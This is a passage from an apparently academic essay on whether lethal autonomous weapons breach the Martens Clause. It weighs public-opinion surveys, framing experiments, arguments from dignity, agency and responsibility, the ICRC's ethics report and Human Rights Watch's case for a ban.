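| Fieldwork | Poll | Sample | Opposed | In favour | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Carpenter, through YouGov | 1,000 Americans | 55% | 26% | 18% |
| January 2017 | Ipsos | 11,500 adults in 25 countries | 56% | 24% | 19% |
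| December 2018 | Ipsos, for Human Rights Watch | Adults in 26 countries | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | Ipsos, for Human Rights Watch | 20,505 adults in 28 countries | 61% | 21% | 17% |

In the last wave, opponents outnumbered supporters in every country except India, where 56% were in favour. Opposition was highest in Sweden, at 76%. These are the best survey figures that opponents of the weapons have, and they are fairly consistent over time.

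They do not quite show what a global majority thinks, though. The headline figure is an average of countries. Ipsos doesn't adjust such averages for population, according to the method note for a similar poll, *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024), so Norway counts as much as India. In ten of the 28 countries, including China, India and Russia, the online sample was more urban, educated or affluent than the population. South Africa was the only African country polled.

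The reasons people gave matter more for a claim about conscience. In the last wave, 61% of respondents opposed the weapons. Among these opponents, 66% agreed that machines should not be allowed to kill because this crosses a moral line, 53% worried about accountability, 42% worried about technical failures, and 24% thought the weapons would be illegal. The people who objected specifically to letting machines kill were therefore about 40% of everyone surveyed, a large minority.

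In 2013 Carpenter asked people to explain their answers in their own words. She found that supporters of autonomous weapons mostly wanted to protect American troops. The political science site Good Authority reported that opponents worried about foreign civilians and about who would be morally accountable. Hardly anyone argued that robots would commit fewer war crimes than soldiers. Carpenter concluded that public opinion was split but that the public conscience favoured caution. Asking for reasons is a sensible way to separate conscience from preference, but the researcher has to decide which reasons count as moral, and wanting to keep young conscripts alive is also a moral reason.

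### Wording, and the quarrel between Carpenter and Horowitz

Even within one survey, the size of the majority against autonomous weapons can depend on the question. In 2015 the Open Roboethics initiative, a research group at the University of British Columbia, surveyed more than a thousand people from 54 countries, fewer than twenty per country on average. *Most people want fully autonomous weapons banned* (Corpuz-Bosshart, 2015) reports that 67% wanted a worldwide ban and that more than 80% said the weapons should not be used for aggression. Human Rights Watch cites the same survey as finding that 56% opposed developing and using them.

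A YouGov poll of October 2019 produced another high figure. Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019) reports that 73% of respondents in ten European countries thought their country should "work towards an international ban". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the poll, and the question included no arguments for or against a ban. Respondents also lose nothing if their country works towards a ban through diplomacy, but they might if it gave up a weapon in a war.

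Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, tested whether opinion changes when people have something to lose. In an experiment published in 2016, he asked some Americans about autonomous weapons without giving any context, and 48% opposed them, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. He told others that the weapons would protect American troops, and varied whether he described them as more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. He concluded that it was too early to argue that public opposition puts autonomous weapons in breach of the clause.

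Carpenter replied that Horowitz's questions were leading, since all of his scenarios presented advantages and none mentioned robots malfunctioning or slaughtering civilians. Her main objection was that the experiment measured how readily people depart from their moral baseline when an expert invites them to. Conscience is supposed to restrain self-interest, so evidence that people sometimes put self-interest first does not show that they had no moral objection.

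Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, denied that he had tried to measure the public conscience. He argued that politicians and campaigners will frame the issue in any real debate, so researchers should find out how frames work. He had included a condition in which the weapons were no more effective than others, but left out one in which they were worse, because Carpenter's survey already showed opposition. He also pointed out that asking a question without context has problems too, since a pacifist will oppose autonomous weapons simply because they are weapons.

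Carpenter seems right that a person can be talked out of a moral position they really held. Some of the shifts in these surveys fit her account well. Brookings, an American research institute, polled 2,000 adult internet users in August 2018 and found that support for developing AI for warfare rose if adversaries were doing the same. Rivalry is the sort of pressure that conscience is meant to withstand. But her argument is harder to reconcile with an experiment in which people changed their minds for the sake of civilians.

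### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka of Charles University in Prague ran that experiment in June 2022 on 999 American adults. In the scenario in *Algorithmic Aversion*, a UN-mandated force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria learns of a suspected training camp in a village. The commander can send a drone whose human pilot decides what to hit or an autonomous drone whose program decides, and participants chose between the two. Both options were armed drones, so general opposition to weapons could not explain the choice, which met Horowitz's point about pacifists.

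The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups. One group received no information about errors. Two groups read that, according to data from earlier operations, the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and one of these groups also read that officers would be held responsible for any unlawful killing of civilians. The last two groups read that, according to the data, the piloted drone was more likely to make this mistake, somewhat more likely in one group and much more likely in the other.

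Without information on errors, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it doubled when the risks were equal, and rose about tenfold again when the piloted drone was modestly more error-prone. Starting from 7%, those ratios imply that roughly 13% and then 60% would choose it. A much larger safety advantage had little further effect, and the promise of accountable officers had no significant effect.

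A separate survey of 300 people helps explain the 7%. On average, they guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55% of the time and the piloted drone about 37% of the time. Much of the resistance to autonomous weapons therefore comes from a belief that they make more mistakes. That belief doesn't explain all of it, because people who thought the risks were roughly equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone. Participants who scored high on a measure of concern for human dignity were also more likely to choose the piloted drone, but many of them switched to the autonomous one when the piloted drone was riskier. In another survey, of 1,037 people, 41% said it was less ethical for a program to kill than for a pilot, but 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two drones.

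*Mind over Metal*, a later study by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, repeated the same team's test with Americans, Brazilians, Germans and Chinese. According to the summary by the Peace Research Center Prague, information about targeting errors influenced people in all four countries in similar ways, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. The similar results across countries and enemies weaken the objection that the first experiment measured only American attitudes to terrorists.

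### The surveys of 2026

Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed*, classify people's attitudes by whether they are held as moral convictions and whether they concern the weapon's inherent nature or its results. In two large American surveys, moral conviction was common, but opponents had mixed reasons, and some attitudes depended on outcomes, above all the protection of civilians. This makes Carpenter's distinction between conscience and calculation less clear, because a person can hold a moral conviction about outcomes.

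The newest large survey is less favourable to a ban than the Ipsos waves were. In January 2026 Ipsos questioned 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, for a German research institute. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked how appropriate six military uses of AI were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". The autonomous system was the least popular use in every country. Yet the paper reports that its average rating fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint once as 3.5, but on this scale it is 4.)

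Ipsos had asked its earlier question in seven of the nine countries, and opponents had outnumbered supporters in all seven. In 2026, the average rating in six of them leaned slightly towards approval. This doesn't show that the public changed its mind, because the 2026 item describes a defensive system that destroys "enemy units", with no mention of the United Nations or of moral implications, and an average rating isn't the same measure as a count of opponents. The war in Ukraine may have changed opinion too, but the data can't separate its effect from those of the new wording and measure.

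To test how far principle explains people's answers, Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether machines should ever make decisions about life and death without human control, and whether lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable. People who objected on principle were less willing to accept the autonomous defence system, but the belief that AI benefits society was about four times as strong a predictor of people's answers. Principled opposition had almost no bearing on overall attitudes to military AI. If these data reflect a public conscience, it concerns lethal force without human control and does not extend to decision-support systems.

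### Can a changeable opinion dictate anything?

A dictate is a command, and it would be odd to call a public view a command if it disappears when a pollster rewords the question. The gap between 56% and 67% in the Open Roboethics survey shows this problem, so no single percentage can prove what the public conscience requires. A court would at least want several surveys with different wording and sponsors.

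Someone who rejects an autonomous drone when it kills more civilians than the alternative, and accepts it when it kills fewer, is consistently applying one principle, which is to spare civilians. That principle is a dictate of conscience in the ordinary sense, but the law already contains it in the rules on distinction and precaution. Those rules permit an autonomous weapon that protects civilians better than the alternative, so the principle can't support a ban on autonomy as such.

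Opponents of autonomous weapons can still draw on two findings from the experiments. First, even when the piloted drone was much more dangerous to civilians, a substantial minority chose it, perhaps a third if the published ratios are applied to the 7% baseline. Some may not have believed the figures, but others probably object to machines that decide to kill, whatever the results. Second, people start by assuming that the machine makes more mistakes. A fair summary of the majority's judgement might be that armies should not use such weapons until someone has shown that they are safer. On the middle reading of the clause, that judgement could help a lawyer decide how much testing the duty of precaution requires.

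### A weapon that few people know

Horowitz raised a more basic doubt in April 2016, when the ICRC referred to public conscience in a statement on autonomous weapons. He told *Popular Science* that public awareness of such weapons was low around the world, so one should "be careful about leaping to judgments" on where the public conscience stands (*The International Community Is About To Debate Killer Robots*). He had made a similar point the month before in his reply to Carpenter, using the political scientist John Zaller's term "non-attitudes" for answers that people produce on the spot because a pollster asked. He wrote that the bar for claiming to speak for humanity should be high, including for anyone who claims that a weapon does not violate the public conscience.

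One reply is that the answers do not look random. Horowitz's own baseline, from an unrepresentative sample, roughly matched Carpenter's, and the Ipsos surveys found opposition in nearly every country surveyed. This shows a common first reaction, which could come from films about killer robots as easily as from moral reflection. People needed no technical knowledge to feel revulsion at deliberate blinding, but autonomy is harder to react to because it is a property of how a weapon works, which is difficult to picture.

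If people don't know about a weapon, its owner can't claim that they approve of it. But on the broad reading, the party that alleges a violation has to prove that the public conscience condemns the weapon, so a lack of evidence either way favours the army that wants to use it.

The passage of time may better answer the objection that low awareness made the 2013 results unreliable. By 2026 autonomous drones were in use in Ukraine, and newspapers had covered AI-assisted targeting in the American strikes on Iran, so on this reasoning later surveys should carry more weight. They confirm that people treat lethal force without human oversight as a special case, but there is little sign that familiarity has turned unease into a demand for prohibition.

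### Sparrow's public deliberation

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, accepts most of these criticisms of polling but still thinks that public conscience can be a source of law. In 2017 he wrote on the ICRC's law and policy blog, which publishes outside authors in their own name, that nobody has a reliable way to find out what most of the world's people think, and that poll answers change with the wording of the questions. He added that public opinion can change fast, which would leave the content of the law uncertain.

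He does not trust experts in the ethics of new weapons on their own either, because they tend to be citizens of the powerful countries that develop them and are often close to the military. Their majority view would reflect the interests of those countries and their militaries.

Sparrow's alternative draws on theories of deliberative democracy. In these theories, people who argue in public have to give reasons that others could accept, which moves them away from narrow self-interest and towards the common good. The more people with different perspectives take part, the more confident we can be that the conclusion rests on reasons. Sparrow therefore distinguishes "the conscience of the public", a mere sum of opinions, from "the public conscience", the conclusions of an open and inclusive debate at many levels. He gives expert opinion extra weight because experts deliberate, but less weight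 when material interests distort their debate.

This fits the clause better than polling does. It explains why conscience could bind people who would have answered a questionnaire differently, much as a jury's verdict differs from the average of its members' first impressions. It also gives the phrase a meaning of its own, which is why Sparrow thinks it supports the broad reading. He has argued elsewhere that autonomous weapons violate the human rights of combatants, but he regards that argument as one contribution to the debate among many and doesn't claim that the debate has condemned the weapons.

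The weak point in Sparrow's account is that it has no procedure for deciding when the debate is over. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, with scientists and campaigners present, and years later they still disagreed about the main question. Either side can also claim that interests distorted any conclusion it dislikes. The account probably works best where public argument has already produced near-agreement, as on torture or slavery, but treaties usually already cover those cases. On autonomous weapons, the widest agreement is on the more general need to keep human control over the use of force. Human Rights Watch reports that almost every state that spoke at the Geneva meeting of April 2018 stressed this need.

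Researchers could test part of the theory on a small scale. In a deliberative poll, organisers give a random sample of citizens balanced briefings, let them question experts from both sides and then survey them again. If most participants in several countries still opposed autonomous weapons afterwards, Horowitz's complaint about uninformed answers would be much weaker.

### Open letters and parliamentary resolutions

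Opponents of the weapons can also point to people who did study the subject and then took a public position. Human Rights Watch argues that such statements reflect conscience better than surveys do, and its 2018 report lists many of them:

- In 2013 more than 270 experts signed a call for a ban from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics.
- In 2014 more than 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners, individuals and organisations, wrote that it was "unconscionable" to develop machines that could kill without human intervention.
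- In 2015 AI and robotics researchers published an open letter for a ban, which more than 3,500 scientists had signed by June 2018.
- In July 2018 AI researchers and companies pledged to take no part in developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. By the end of the month more than 2,850 individuals and 223 organisations had signed.

The signatories were informed, and many of them knew the technology better than any government lawyer. Still, we can learn little from thousands of signatures about the scientists who read the letters and declined to sign. The letters are also not fully independent of each other, because the robot arms control committee co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and the group that helped organise the Nobel letter sat on the Campaign's steering committee.

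Their reasons also differ. The 2013 call rested largely on doubts about whether robots could identify targets accurately, a concern that better technology might remove. The 2015 letter warned mainly of an arms race and allowed that AI could make battlefields safer for civilians. These are serious reasons, but they are predictions about consequences rather than findings that the act itself is unconscionable.

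The 2018 pledge is the best evidence of conscience among them because it explicitly includes a moral objection to letting machines take lives for which others, or nobody, would be culpable. Its signatories also promised to refuse work on autonomous weapons, which is a greater commitment than asking governments to act.

Parliaments stand between the public and governments, since their members are elected and have to debate before they vote. In February 2014 the European Parliament called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but the resolution was about armed drones and, as the Italian legal scholar Diego Mauri notes, touched on the issue only incidentally. Such a resolution is some evidence of considered judgement, but it would be better evidence if the members had debated autonomous weapons as their main subject.

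### The Holy See

The views of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, count as public conscience under several meanings of the term. The Holy See takes part in the Geneva talks as a state, speaks for a long tradition of moral reasoning, and believes it is stating a moral truth. Mauri's *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* traces its statements from 2014 to 2019.

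At the first expert meeting in May 2014, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi said that machines may not replace humans in decisions over life and death. Such decisions, he said, call for compassion and insight, which nobody can program. A longer paper in 2015 added prudence, the ability to judge a particular situation from experience. It argued that a human soldier can break the letter of a rule to preserve its spirit, while a machine applies the rule it has been given.

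In 2016 the Holy See said human control requires that someone can at least call off the attack, that the operator knows the machine's possible courses of action well, and that the environment is fully known and limited. The Harpy would fail this test, because its crew can no longer stop it once it has found a matching radar. The Holy See is mainly concerned, however, with weapons that strike people.

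Unlike most others, this position would not change if the technology improved. Many critics say that today's machines can't distinguish civilians from combatants, an objection that would no longer apply once machines could. The Holy See objects even to a machine that kills only lawful targets and leaves no doubt about who is responsible. This corresponds to the choice of people in the Prague experiment who still preferred the pilot when the pilot was more likely to hit civilians.

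Mauri sees a legal weakness in the argument from compassion. No rule requires a soldier to spare a lawful target, so a machine that shows such a target no mercy does nothing forbidden to a human. He thinks the Martens Clause could give the moral argument legal standing because it refers directly to humanity and conscience, and that the Holy See is well placed to make this case.

The Holy See's view is limited evidence of what the public thinks. Other religious leaders share it, and in 2014 more than 160, including Buddhists, Muslims, Jews and Protestants, signed a declaration that called the weapons "an affront to human dignity". But leaders don't necessarily speak for their followers. In Italy and Spain, both largely Catholic by tradition, the average respondent in January 2026 still rated the fully autonomous defence system slightly on the acceptable side.

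## Whether killing by machine offends the principles of humanity

The Holy See's objection to killing by machine does not depend on public opinion, so it fits better under the Martens Clause's other moral standard, the principles of humanity. Unlike an appeal to public conscience, which needs evidence of what people judge, an appeal to humanity needs a reason why some way of treating people is wrong. That reason could be good even if most people rejected it.

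### What humanity adds to the existing rules

The ban on unnecessary suffering concerns what a weapon does to the body. A Hellfire missile causes the same wounds whether an autonomous aircraft, a drone pilot or a helicopter crew fires it, so the ban applies equally to all three. If the principles of humanity only repeated this rule, they would add nothing to the case against autonomous weapons.

Lawyers usually read the principles of humanity as requiring respect for life and dignity, and humanitarian law protects dignity even where nobody suffers. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow gives the example of mutilating enemy corpses. The dead feel nothing, but mutilating them is a war crime because it expresses contempt for their humanity.

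The example is of limited use because a specific rule already protects the dead, and the Geneva Conventions' ban on "outrages upon personal dignity" protects prisoners and others who are out of the fight. The lawful target of an autonomous weapon is still in the fight, and the enemy may kill him without warning, in his sleep, and with weapons that leave him dying horribly. Opponents of autonomous weapons therefore have to show that someone the enemy may lawfully kill in these ways still has a claim about who, or what, selects him as a target. They have argued this from dignity, human agency and responsibility.

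### The argument from dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. He told the CCW meeting of April 2016 that a machine reduces people to "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argues that anyone who takes a life must first understand its value. Their reasoning can be set out like this:

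1. Every person has a worth that does not depend on their usefulness to others, and enemy soldiers keep it in war.
2. Anyone who deliberately kills a person must respect that worth.
3. Only a being that understands the value of a life can respect it.
4. When an autonomous weapon selects a person, no such being decides on that person's death.
5. So the killing violates the person's dignity, even if a soldier could lawfully have killed them.

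If respect is a state of mind, a sniper who despises the enemy and enjoys killing them violates the dignity of everyone he shoots, even if he shoots only lawful targets, and humanitarian law does nothing about it. Zając (2020) makes this argument against Docherty in *No Right To Mercy*, adding that very few soldiers in history have reflected on the value of a life before firing, and that nobody could check whether they had. He concludes that respecting an enemy means obeying the laws of war, which a machine might also do.

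The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that motives matter. They think it would be wrong to send a known sociopath into combat, even if he followed every rule, because he could not act for moral reasons, and neither can a machine. Zając answers that people object to the sociopath because they don't trust him to keep following the rules. That distrust probably explains much of the unease. A defender of dignity could require only that the killer be capable of respect, even if he feels contempt. This would distinguish a contemptuous sniper from a machine, but the sniper's victims would gain only the possibility of respect, since he showed them none.

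Artillery is a harder case, because even a well-meaning gunner fires at map coordinates and never learns whom she killed. Sparrow raises this kind of difficulty against his own side. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that whatever we do to a person intentionally "must be aimed at him as a subject". Nobody seems to do this when a robot picks the target. But Sparrow reasons that a robot that is not a moral agent is a tool, so the relationship that matters is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. An officer who launches a cruise missile doesn't know her victims either, and cruise missiles have not been rejected in the ethics of war.

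So Sparrow drops the claim that the relationship is missing and argues instead that it is disrespectful. In his view, what counts as respectful treatment depends partly on shared social understandings, as it does with corpses, and most people already feel that sending a robot to kill shows profound disrespect for human life. He admits that this makes the case against the weapons "much weaker than critics might prefer".

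It also makes the principles of humanity depend on public conscience, which is hard to measure. The evidence on dignity is mixed. The ICRC cites a 2017 survey of the American public and Dutch defence ministry staff, in which a lack of respect for dignity was one of the main objections to autonomous weapons, even when a human-operated drone would have had the same consequences. But most respondents in one of the Prague team's surveys saw no difference in dignity between autonomous and human-operated drones.

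Amoroso (2017), in *Jus in bello and jus ad bellum arguments against autonomy*, welcomes this dependence. He concedes that nobody can deduce a ban on autonomous weapons from the idea of humanity alone, and thinks the clause refers to public conscience partly to give that idea some content. This reading is coherent, but it leaves the principles of humanity with little force of their own.

### Doubts about dignity as a ground

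The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher is the leading critic of the word "dignity". In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, Birnbacher (2016) complains that writers use it for the whole human species, for anything immoral, or simply to express disgust. According to Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Birnbacher instead ties dignity to a short list of individual rights, including protection from severe humiliation and from being used as a mere instrument for someone else's purposes.

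Birnbacher thinks only civilians have a complaint under this test, since soldiers know what war involves. Civilians who live under unpredictable weapons may feel a dread so severe that it violates their dignity, much as torture does. But remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread, so the complaint is not about autonomy. Zając rightly objects to leaving soldiers out. Killing an enemy soldier treacherously or with a needlessly cruel weapon can wrong him, even though he is a lawful target.

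Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, distinguishes two ideas of dignity in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog. If dignity is a value that comes from people's ability to direct their own lives, every lethal weapon destroys it. If it is a high rank that all humans share, being killed by something of lower rank might be an insult, but then so would being killed by an animal or a virus. She recommends dropping the word until people agree on what it means.

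Pop's comparison with animals and viruses overlooks the people who launch autonomous weapons. Nobody is insulted by a virus, because nobody sent it. But if a general released tigers into the enemy's trenches, the soldiers there could reasonably feel insulted by the general, and the complaint about autonomous weapons can likewise be directed at the people who launch them. Opponents still have to explain why killing this way is more insulting than killing with a shell, and Leonard Kahn, in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022), finds that they have struggled to. They need a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapon has, and that always violates dignity, and they haven't agreed on one.

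Opponents of autonomous weapons disagree about how much to rely on dignity. Sharkey supports a ban and believes that the weapons offend dignity, but she thinks other weapons do too, and that dignity is "not the most compelling" reason for a ban. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, want to put it first. They point out that an argument about harm to civilians implies that machines may kill soldiers as long as civilians are safe. The dignity argument keeps coming back despite its problems because anyone who wants to protect soldiers from accurate machines needs either this argument or another that doesn't depend on the machines making mistakes.

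### The argument from human agency

Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that killing is arbitrary unless it follows from a considered and informed human judgement. The rules of war, he pointed out, need interpretation in a way that the rules of chess do not. Heyns put the point from the victim's side: the target of a machine has no way, "futile or not", of appealing to the enemy's humanity. Combined, the argument is:

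1. The laws of war permit soldiers to kill enemy fighters but do not oblige them to.
2. Before anyone deliberately kills a person, a human being should be able to consider the case and hold back.
3. An autonomous weapon strikes whenever what it detects matches its stored description of a target.
4. So the people it targets lose a protection that humanity requires.

The first premise is sound, and the third is true of any weapon that nobody can recall. The dispute is about the second. The Swiss lawyer Marco Sassòli answers that an attack is lawful if it meets the law's objective requirements, whoever or whatever makes the decision. Zając adds that a process can't be arbitrary if it reliably gives lawful results. But reliability doesn't seem to be enough. A court that convicted people based on a computer's guesses would deny them a trial even if the guesses were always right, and Asaro compares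 decisions to kill with decisions in court. The comparison doesn't help enemy soldiers much, though, because armies have never given them a hearing.

Zając considers the appeal to mercy the only argument from dignity that does not reduce to another kind. He tests it on a case from the American Civil War. When the Confederates abandoned Richmond in 1865, the Union general Ulysses Grant saw their troops crowding across a bridge but did not bring up his artillery, explaining that he "had not the heart" to fire on defeated, fleeing men. Over the following week, Grant's soldiers had to fight some of the troops he had spared. Zając concludes that mercy usually shifts danger onto one's own side, and that ordinary soldiers, unlike generals, have no authority to impose such a risk on their comrades. He therefore thinks the loss of mercy can't justify a global ban.

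Grant's case also shows that mercy in modern war can consist of deciding not to use a weapon, and a commander can still decide not to launch an autonomous drone. But an autonomous weapon removes the chance to reconsider between launch and strike. A shell in flight removes it too, but only for seconds or minutes, whereas a Harpy can search for hours while the situation below it changes. So the argument about mercy is stronger the longer a weapon searches and the larger the area it covers. A commander could largely answer it by watching the weapon and keeping the ability to call it off.

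Birnbacher doubts that the mere possibility of mercy matters to a person who doesn't receive it. Even if that is right, over thousands of attacks some soldiers do hold back, and the people they spare survive. The mercy argument is therefore partly about suffering, and opponents can answer it by arguing that machines would reduce suffering. Zając expects that machines, which don't need to protect themselves, could take more risks to capture or wound an enemy instead of killing him. Nobody knows whether this would save more lives than human mercy does.

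Anti-personnel mines are the nearest thing to a precedent. A soldier who lays one doesn't know who will step on it or when, and the US Defense Department's law of war manual says that mines may count as "rudimentary autonomous weapons". Most states have banned them under a 1997 treaty. But the ICRC campaigned for the ban mainly because of what mines did to civilians, often years after the fighting ended, so the treaty doesn't establish that killing without a human decision is inhumane.

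One detail of the treaty does fit the agency argument. The treaty covers mines set off by a person's presence or touch, but it lets soldiers use a similar charge if one of them triggers it on command. That soldier can see who is there, however, so concern for civilians is enough to explain this detail too.

### The argument from responsibility

Sparrow made the best-known version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007), where he asked whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity. It runs roughly as follows:

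1. It is wrong to wage war with a weapon unless someone can answer for the deaths it causes.
2. A person can answer for a death only if they chose the victim or could foresee and control what the weapon would do.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects its own target, the programmer and the commander did neither, and the machine is not something that anyone can meaningfully punish.
4. So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

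The older weapons count against the second half of this argument more than the first. A soldier who lays mines across a school path never chooses a victim, but he is plainly responsible for the children they kill. A ship's captain who switches on an automatic gun beside a ferry route is responsible for what it hits. Both are responsible because they used a dangerous weapon where they could foresee harm. The contemptuous sniper is also clearly responsible, since he chose every victim. Responsibility disappears only when nobody could have foreseen what the weapon did.

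Amoroso thinks this will happen often, because the behaviour of complex systems in a changing environment is hard to predict. He goes through the proposed remedies and finds each of them lacking:

- Command responsibility makes a superior liable for crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. A commander may be unable to predict the machine's crime, and it may act too fast to stop.
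- Some lawyers would hold the officials who develop and buy the weapon responsible. They may be just as unable to predict what it will do.
- A new offence of "opaque recklessness" would cover a commander who knew that the weapon was dangerous without knowing exactly how. Amoroso fears that it would make scapegoats of whoever stood closest to the machine.
- Making the state or the manufacturer pay would compensate victims, but it would not punish or deter anyone in the way that criminal law does.

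Amoroso's objection to the third remedy is the least convincing. Someone who releases a weapon near civilians without knowing how it will behave has done something blameworthy, so punishing them for that choice is not scapegoating. He is more convincing when he says that states would be reluctant to widen their own soldiers' liability. He also points out that even if engineers made the machine predictable, there would hardly ever be a direct perpetrator, only people who answer for what a machine did, and he doubts that this captures the seriousness of a war crime.

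Sparrow has since become more cautious. In 2016 he wrote that the argument probably depends on a stricter idea of autonomy than most weapons meet, and that at least some of the weapons then in development would simply carry out the intentions of their users.

### How the ICRC ranked the concerns

In August 2017 the ICRC held a two-day round table in Geneva with fourteen experts, including Sparrow, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, roboticists, ethicists and UN officials. In April 2018 it published a report, *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, with the ICRC's own conclusions, which the participants did not necessarily share.

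The ICRC gave less weight to objections based on the limits of current technology, since future technology is hard to predict. It concentrated on objections that would remain however good the machines became. It first listed the loss of human agency and the responsibility that goes with it, the loss of dignity, and the growing physical and psychological distance between soldiers and the battlefield. Its final list of core concerns leaves out distance, probably because that concern also applies to remotely piloted drones.

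The ICRC's summary of the report calls the loss of human agency the "foremost" concern, and treats the loss of responsibility and dignity as related. This order makes sense because a person who really makes the decision can also show respect and answer for the result. The ICRC wanted a direct connection between a person's reasons for activating the weapon in particular circumstances and the consequences of the attack. It did not think it was enough that "humans have developed, deployed and activated the weapon system". It accepted that some autonomy could be compatible with this connection, but left open how close the connection must be.

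For the ICRC, the most important circumstance was whether the weapon targets people or objects. It concluded that ethical concerns might rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons altogether, but might only limit weapons aimed at objects, depending on the danger to people. It later turned this distinction into a recommendation to governments. The distinction matters ethically because a missile, unlike a person, has no dignity and no claim to mercy. It also matters in practice because a soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded immediately stops being a lawful target, so the ICRC doubted that anyone could write a technical description of an "enemy combatant" for a machine to match.

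Ship-defence guns support the distinction. The American Phalanx uses radar to find incoming missiles and fires at them automatically because a human would be too slow, though the crew can override it. Hardly anyone finds this inhumane. The absence of a human choice of target therefore can't be enough to offend humanity, and the ICRC's concern about delegating decisions to "destroy" is too broad if it covers objects with nobody in or near them.

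But Phalanx also defends ships against aircraft, which usually have pilots, and the radars that the Harpy attacks have crews. In 2003 the Patriot, an American air-defence system with automatic modes, shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. If dignity requires that a human being decide on each death, these people have the same complaint as an infantryman shot by a machine, even though the weapons were aimed at equipment and not at them.

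The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is easier to defend on grounds of control. Warships and tanks are easier to recognise than combatants, and there are often few civilians nearby at sea or in the air, so a commander can better predict what the weapon will do. This makes the distinction a useful approximation, with exceptions on both sides. An autonomous weapon that attacks vehicles on a crowded road may deserve a stricter rule than one that operates for ten minutes against soldiers in an empty desert.

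### If machines kill fewer civilians

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who has worked on autonomous weapons, makes the main moral case for them. He argues that robots could accept more danger to be sure of a target, would have better sensors, would combine information faster, and would not act out of fear or anger. He compares robots with how soldiers actually behave, and cites evidence from American troops in Iraq that they often behave badly. If a robot would kill fewer civilians than those troops, he thinks that is a strong reason to use it.

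Sparrow accepts more of the case for machine reliability than most critics of autonomous weapons do. He wrote in 2016 that machines could become more reliable than people against submarines, aircraft, tanks or artillery in a limited area. In towns, he thought, a machine would need something close to human intelligence to tell a wounded soldier from one lying in ambush.

He also rejects Arkin's standard. He argues that an army can't excuse killing two civilians for every ten fighters by pointing out that other armies kill three, because we expect soldiers not to kill any civilians deliberately or negligently. This is a fair point about deliberate and negligent killing, but it has less force when a commander must attack and choose between a crew and a machine that would make fewer honest mistakes. Choosing the crew would mean accepting extra civilian deaths so that a person makes the decision.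 Jenkins and Purves, replying to Sparrow in another article titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), argue that using the machine here would be consistent with respect. They call the moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory".

Some supporters of the weapons add that civilians would choose them. Brian Williams, a historian, reports that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to the much more destructive operations of the Pakistani army. Sparrow answers that a choice between two threats is not meaningful consent. He is right, but the preference is still evidence of which threat those people consider worse. Koch asks in *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* (2024) whether precise weapons that kill at once might even be better for dignity than older ones that left soldiers to die slowly.

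There are two better replies to Arkin. The ICRC points out that precision depends on how people use a weapon, and that in 2018 there was no good evidence that autonomous weapons reduce the risk to civilians. Sharkey notes that the sensors and software that would make a robot accurate could also inform a human commander. If so, the fair comparison is with a well-informed person, and the robot's advantage may be small except in attacks that happen too fast for people or in places where the enemy jams communications.

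If a machine never made a mistake, Sparrow's question about atrocities would not arise, because there would be no war crimes to punish. The mercy argument would keep some force, since it concerns lives that the law allows soldiers to take, but it would have to be weighed against whatever suffering the machine prevented. The dignity argument would be unaffected, as would the ICRC's concern about moral responsibility. The ICRC's concern is that a commander could explain that the dead man matched a description but could not justify killing him in those particular circumstances. An artillery officer who shells a trench can at least say why she fired at that place and time, while a commander who sends out a weapon to search for two days often can't say why it fired where and when it did.

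## Whether the clause already forbids autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic made the fullest attempt to turn these moral objections into a legal case in *Heed the Call*. The report came out in August 2018, just before a meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body where states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. *Heed the Call* argues that states can comply with the Martens Clause only by banning the weapons before armies field them.

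### The argument of *Heed the Call*

The argument has five steps:

1. The Martens Clause applies whenever no treaty specifically deals with a weapon or situation.
2. No treaty specifically deals with fully autonomous weapons.
3. When the clause applies, states must judge the weapon by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.
4. Fully autonomous weapons would contravene both.
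5. So states should make a treaty that bans developing, producing and using them.

Human Rights Watch defines a "fully autonomous" weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control. It wrote in 2018 that no such weapon existed yet, so the term must exclude the Harpy, which already selected the radars it attacked.

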